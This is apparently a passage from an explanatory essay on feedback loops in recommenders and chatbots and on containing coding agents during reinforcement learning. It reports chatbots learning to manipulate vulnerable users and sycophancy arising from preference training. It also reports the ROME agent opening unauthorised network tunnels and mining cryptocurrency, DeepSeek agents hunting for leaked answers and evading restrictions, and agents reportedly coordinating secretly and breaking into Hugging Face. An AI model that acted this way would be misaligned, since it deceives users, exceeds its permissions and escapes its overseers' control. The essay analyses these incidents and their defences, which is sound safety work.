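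Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers part of the problem. If a high-risk system continues to learn after it enters use, its developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. This duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses on the Act's high-risk list and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

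The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants. If a hiring program wrongly scores one group of applicants low, the employer hires few of them and gets little data that could correct the error. An ordinary video feed isn't on the list. Even if it were, Article 15(4) concerns biased outputs, and a recommender could make its users more interested in celebrities without being biased in that sense. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, but this doesn't protect people who keep the default feed.

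### Language models that learn from their users

Chatbots can also learn from user feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to maximise approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to detect. At that rate, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none that involve a vulnerable user.

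Companies have found milder problems with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers trained models to predict whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often approve of the final answer but give no rating to a clarifying question, so the reward favours long answers over useful questions. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. After one version failed, the team used the predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers.

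Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are over-represented among its highest-scoring answers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic, but 50% of its highest-scoring ones are. Training that favours the highest-scoring answers will increase sycophancy, even if nobody intended to reward flattery.

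Feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also reviews evidence of sycophancy in models before any feedback training, though this did not hold for OpenAI's models.

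Training on live users can still bring improvements. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, retrains its model on users' responses. In *Real-time RL for Composer*, it reports that in A/B tests the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. It also warns that models readily learn to exploit such measures. An edit's survival is probably harder to fake than a thumbs-up, but users will also leave an edit in place if they haven't noticed a bug in it.

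These findings concern what the models learn from people's reactions, not whether the people change. To find that out, researchers would have to follow real users for months and compare them with similar users of a different version of the system.

### Which changes to prevent

People want some influence from a recommender. Someone who asks a music service for something new may come to love jazz, and a service that avoided changing anyone's taste would be little use to them. Limits on influence therefore need a way to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

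Comparing people with how they would have been without the recommender doesn't solve this, because whatever they saw instead would also have shaped their tastes. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, and a list of the most popular items makes those items more popular still, so neither is a neutral baseline.

When designers ask people whether they are glad to have changed, the answer may itself be a result of the system changing what they value. Asking beforehand is difficult too, since a person who has never heard jazz can't easily say whether they would like to become a jazz lover.

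A penalty on preference changes faces this difficulty because designers have to choose a baseline to compare people's tastes with. Hiding the incentive doesn't require a baseline, because it removes the system's reason to change people without measuring how they change. For the same reason, it can't detect accidental harmful changes.

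## ROME: a coding agent that acted outside its sandbox during training

A recommender can only choose from a list of items, but a coding agent can run any command that its computer accepts. Developers therefore train coding agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to contain a program's effects. In *Let It Flow* (2025), researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba describe training a coding agent called ROME in a sandbox. During training, ROME made unauthorised network connections and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, neither of which was part of its tasks.

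### Eight attempts at one task

ROME is a language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can lead to a different plan, so repeated attempts at the same task vary, which is how the model explores.

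A popular training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times. A program scores every attempt, for example with 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't, and then calculates

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

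Suppose the model succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts. All eight fail with probability 0.95^8, or 66%, so only about a third of groups contain a success. In a group with one success, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The advantage is about 2.65 for the success and about −0.38 for each failure.

When all eight attempts in a group fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group contributes nothing to the update. The same is true when all eight succeed. At a success rate of 95%, two thirds of groups contribute nothing, compared with fewer than 1% at 50%.

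Making more attempts helps, but it takes more computation. With 64 attempts and a 5% success rate, 96% of groups contain a success, but this takes eight times as much computation. If the success rate is 0.01%, even 64 attempts produce a success in only 0.6% of groups, and random variation works about as badly as it did on the lock with twenty switches.

GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a successful attempt includes a pointless command, training makes that command more likely along with the useful ones. This effect tends to cancel out over many groups if the command is as common in failed attempts as in successful ones.

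### Losing variety and drifting away

As training favours whatever has worked, the model's attempts become more alike. *RePO* (2025) calls this a common drawback of GRPO. Suppose a model uses approach B in 10% of its attempts, so 57% of groups of eight include B at least once. If B fails the first few times and its share drops to 1%, only 8% of groups include it. B may still be the better approach, but the model now seldom collects the evidence that would show this, like the mopping robot that gave up on its second technique.

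At the extreme, the model makes the same attempt every time. Jang, Falck and colleagues explain in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that all the scores in a group are then equal, and only a penalty for drifting from its starting point still changes the model. Developers try to keep attempts varied by adjusting how the program draws tokens or adding a bonus for less predictable output.

The drift penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and a frozen copy of the starting model. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a limit on how far the trained model can deviate from that copy. CPO's trust region used the same measure, but was re-centered on the new policy after each update.

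Suppose the starting model uses approach B in 20% of attempts, B succeeds 10 percentage points more often than the alternative, and β is 0.1. Raising B's share to 50% adds 0.03 to the average score and brings a penalty of 0.022, for a net gain. Raising it to 90% adds 0.07, but the penalty is 0.115, so training settles well below 90%.

The penalty gives little protection against rare harmful actions. If training raises the probability of a harmful command from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold increase, the penalty at the same β is only about 0.004, so a tiny gain in average score would outweigh it.

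### A shop, a billing system and invented customers

ROME has 30 billion parameters, which is small for a capable coding agent, and the team built it on Alibaba's Qwen3 model. Most of its training came before any trial and error, when it learned to imitate recordings of stronger models at work, including recordings where those models made mistakes and then corrected them.

Some of this material came from simulated tools. The team used real product catalogues to build an online shop where an agent could search, open pages, choose a size or colour and place an order. Other simulations imitated file and billing systems. Language models played the users, and a program checked results, such as whether the agent had bought a product with the right attributes. A mistaken order in the simulated shop spends no real money, but real customers may behave differently from simulated ones, another case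 of the sim-to-real gap.

For the reinforcement learning stage, the team selected about 2,000 moderately difficult tasks from about 60,000 candidates, judging difficulty by how often several existing models passed. The calculation with groups of eight shows why this makes sense, although ROME's algorithm, a variant of an older method called REINFORCE, didn't compare attempts with a group average. ROME earned a reward only if its code passed all the tests. The team uploaded the test files after each attempt ended, so ROME couldn't read them while it worked.

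If no attempt at a task succeeds, this method has no successes to reinforce either. The team therefore started some attempts partway through a successful recording. Suppose a task depends on three decisions, and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. If it starts from the beginning, it succeeds in 0.8% of attempts, so eight attempts have a 6% chance of including a success. If all eight start just before the last decision, with the first two already made correctly, that chance is 83%. Once the model has learned the last decision, attempts can start just before the second one. Tracey and colleagues similarly started some tokamak simulations in the middle of a discharge.

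Every coding task ran in its own sandbox. According to *Let It Flow*, if an agent crashed or damaged its files, the damage would stay inside that sandbox, and separate rules restricted each sandbox's network access.

The simulated shop offers only the actions its designers wrote, and orders placed there exist only in the simulation. A coding sandbox, by contrast, runs real software on a real machine. If it has a working route to the internet, an agent's commands can open connections to outside computers.

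### The firewall's alerts

The first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which was outside the training system. Early one morning, it flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured network rule or a break-in from outside.

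But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent itself had started the actions that led to the traffic.

*Let It Flow* highlights two cases. In one, ROME opened and used a connection from a cloud server to an outside computer, a type of connection that can bypass protections against incoming traffic. In the other, it diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining, which raised costs and exposed the company to legal risk. ROME was not prompted to do either, and neither was needed to complete its tasks.

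The matching timestamps and logs are good evidence that ROME's commands caused the traffic. The paper doesn't report how many episodes there were, how long the mining lasted or how much money was involved.

The team concluded that a language-model agent can spontaneously produce dangerous, unauthorised behaviour during reinforcement learning. They called the actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under this kind of training. The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour is weaker. Showing this would require running the model from before that training on the same tasks and comparing the rates, and they report no such comparison.

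Chance may account for part of ROME's behavior. The model had learned from a large amount of text and code, some of which presumably dealt with network connections and cryptocurrency mining. If one attempt in 100,000 included such an action, a million attempts would produce about ten cases, even if training never made the action more likely. Reinforcement learning could also have accidentally reinforced the action if an attempt that included it happened to pass its tests. Either explanation fits what the team published.

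### Motives added by the press

The incident takes up only a few paragraphs of a long technical paper. Most coverage came in March 2026, about three months after the paper. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) followed the paper fairly closely and included the team's early belief that it was dealing with an ordinary breach. In *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), Axios wrote that the agent "went rogue" and started a "side hustle".

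Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that ROME did this because it had apparently worked out that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. *Let It Flow* attributes no such reasoning to ROME, and its statement that the tasks didn't require these actions counts against this explanation.

Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident to "convergent instrumental goals", the theory that capable agents will seek things like resources whatever their final aim. It may have done so partly because the team used the word "instrumental". An agent that seeks resources for a purpose should use them, or at least seek them more often when they would help. The published evidence doesn't test either prediction.

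The OECD incident database's entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is no better as evidence of what happened, because its summary is AI-generated. Its explanation of why the event counts as an incident is also AI-generated, and relies on unrelated matters such as a lawsuit over a chatbot and explicit content from AI-powered toys.

### An assumed bound

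Bounded exploration is safe only if the agent can't leave the bounds. On Google's server floor, the program enforced the limits on every setting. ROME's team also expected the sandbox to contain its agent, but the agent violated what the team called an "assumed execution boundary". *Let It Flow* doesn't explain why the network rules for each sandbox failed to stop the traffic. The firewall detected the violations, but at least one outside connection had already succeeded.

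A test before training could have revealed the gap. For instance, the team could have run an ordinary script inside a sandbox to try connecting to a range of forbidden addresses, and checked that every attempt failed. This would have taken fewer resources than letting a learning agent discover the route, and nobody would have had to predict what the agent might use the connection for.

No one could have predicted every command the agent might run. BCOOLER had only twelve settings to limit, whereas a 20-token command drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible forms. Most are nonsense, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber any list of prohibitions. To prevent mining by banning commands, someone would have to cover every existing mining program and every way of writing a new one. Individually harmless commands can also combine to produce a harmful result, as small changes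 did in the cooling example.

Limits on access are easier to write than limits on actions. The designers list the few outside services a task needs and block all others, instead of listing forbidden commands. The agent can then write any program, but the program can't send data to an address that isn't on the list.

### What a locked door leaves open

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*. One unit of the system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, and over 380,000 at once. The training program specifies which services each task may use. A task might have access to a library of Python packages but not to one for JavaScript. A filter on each sandbox rejects traffic to any service that isn't permitted. The permissions can change when a task moves to a stage with different needs.

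DeepSeek's agents still misbehaved. Some looked for leftover answers in files and messages that the platform used to run the sandboxes. Others used permitted services to find existing versions of the software they were supposed to write. A list of permitted services can't prevent the second behavior, because a connection used to download legitimate components can also be used to download the answer.

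The team restricted access to certain files and communication channels that had given agents an easy way to get answers. The agents were still rewarded for getting answers, and one tried to get around the restriction and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down.

Other failures came from ordinary commands that a person might also run by mistake, with no attempt to get around restrictions. One agent crashed the operating system's kernel by searching too widely for a piece of text, and another filled tens of gigabytes of storage with endless output. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their access controls address only part of the problem and don't provide a general defence against destructive behaviour.

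A larger incident in July 2026 raised the same concern. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board while trying to do well on an internal safety test. They eventually broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI didn't know about this at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

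In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

### Training the agent to stay inside

ROME's team says it responded mainly through training. Axios also reported tighter restrictions, which aren't in the paper's account of the incident. The team went through all its logs and sorted the problems into three groups: harmful actions, failures to respect limits set by people, and behaviour that people can't reliably interpret or audit.

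The team then built a system that plants hazards in ordinary tasks. In a code-editing task, for instance, it might nudge the agent towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. The nudge could come from the instructions, a file in the code or a tool's description. The team produced a safe example solution for each task and planned to use these solutions in both imitation and reinforcement learning.

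It is unknown whether this made violations rarer. *Let It Flow* evaluates ROME on benchmarks for tool use, general problem-solving and command-line work, which don't measure violations.

Training can address actions that access limits can't block. An agent that has to edit a project's files needs permission to change them, and the same permission lets it delete them, so only its policy keeps it from deleting them. Good behavior learned in training also stays with the model after release, when it may be working on a customer's computer outside the developer's sandbox.

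But training only makes an action less likely, as with the penalised Atari agents. The planted hazards cover only dangers that somebody thought of, and ROME's team hadn't anticipated the behaviour that prompted the work. A model could also alter its own exploration to influence what training teaches it, as Jang and colleagues found in experiments.

Training and enforced limits complement each other. An enforced limit reduces the harm from a mistake in training, and developers can use its log of refused connections to see which behaviour the training has failed to remove. If training prevents 99% of attempts and the limit stops 99% of the rest, one in 10,000 gets through. This assumes that the two fail independently, which is doubtful. An agent that has learned to look for gaps will make fewer random mistakes, but a larger share of its remaining attempts will succeed.
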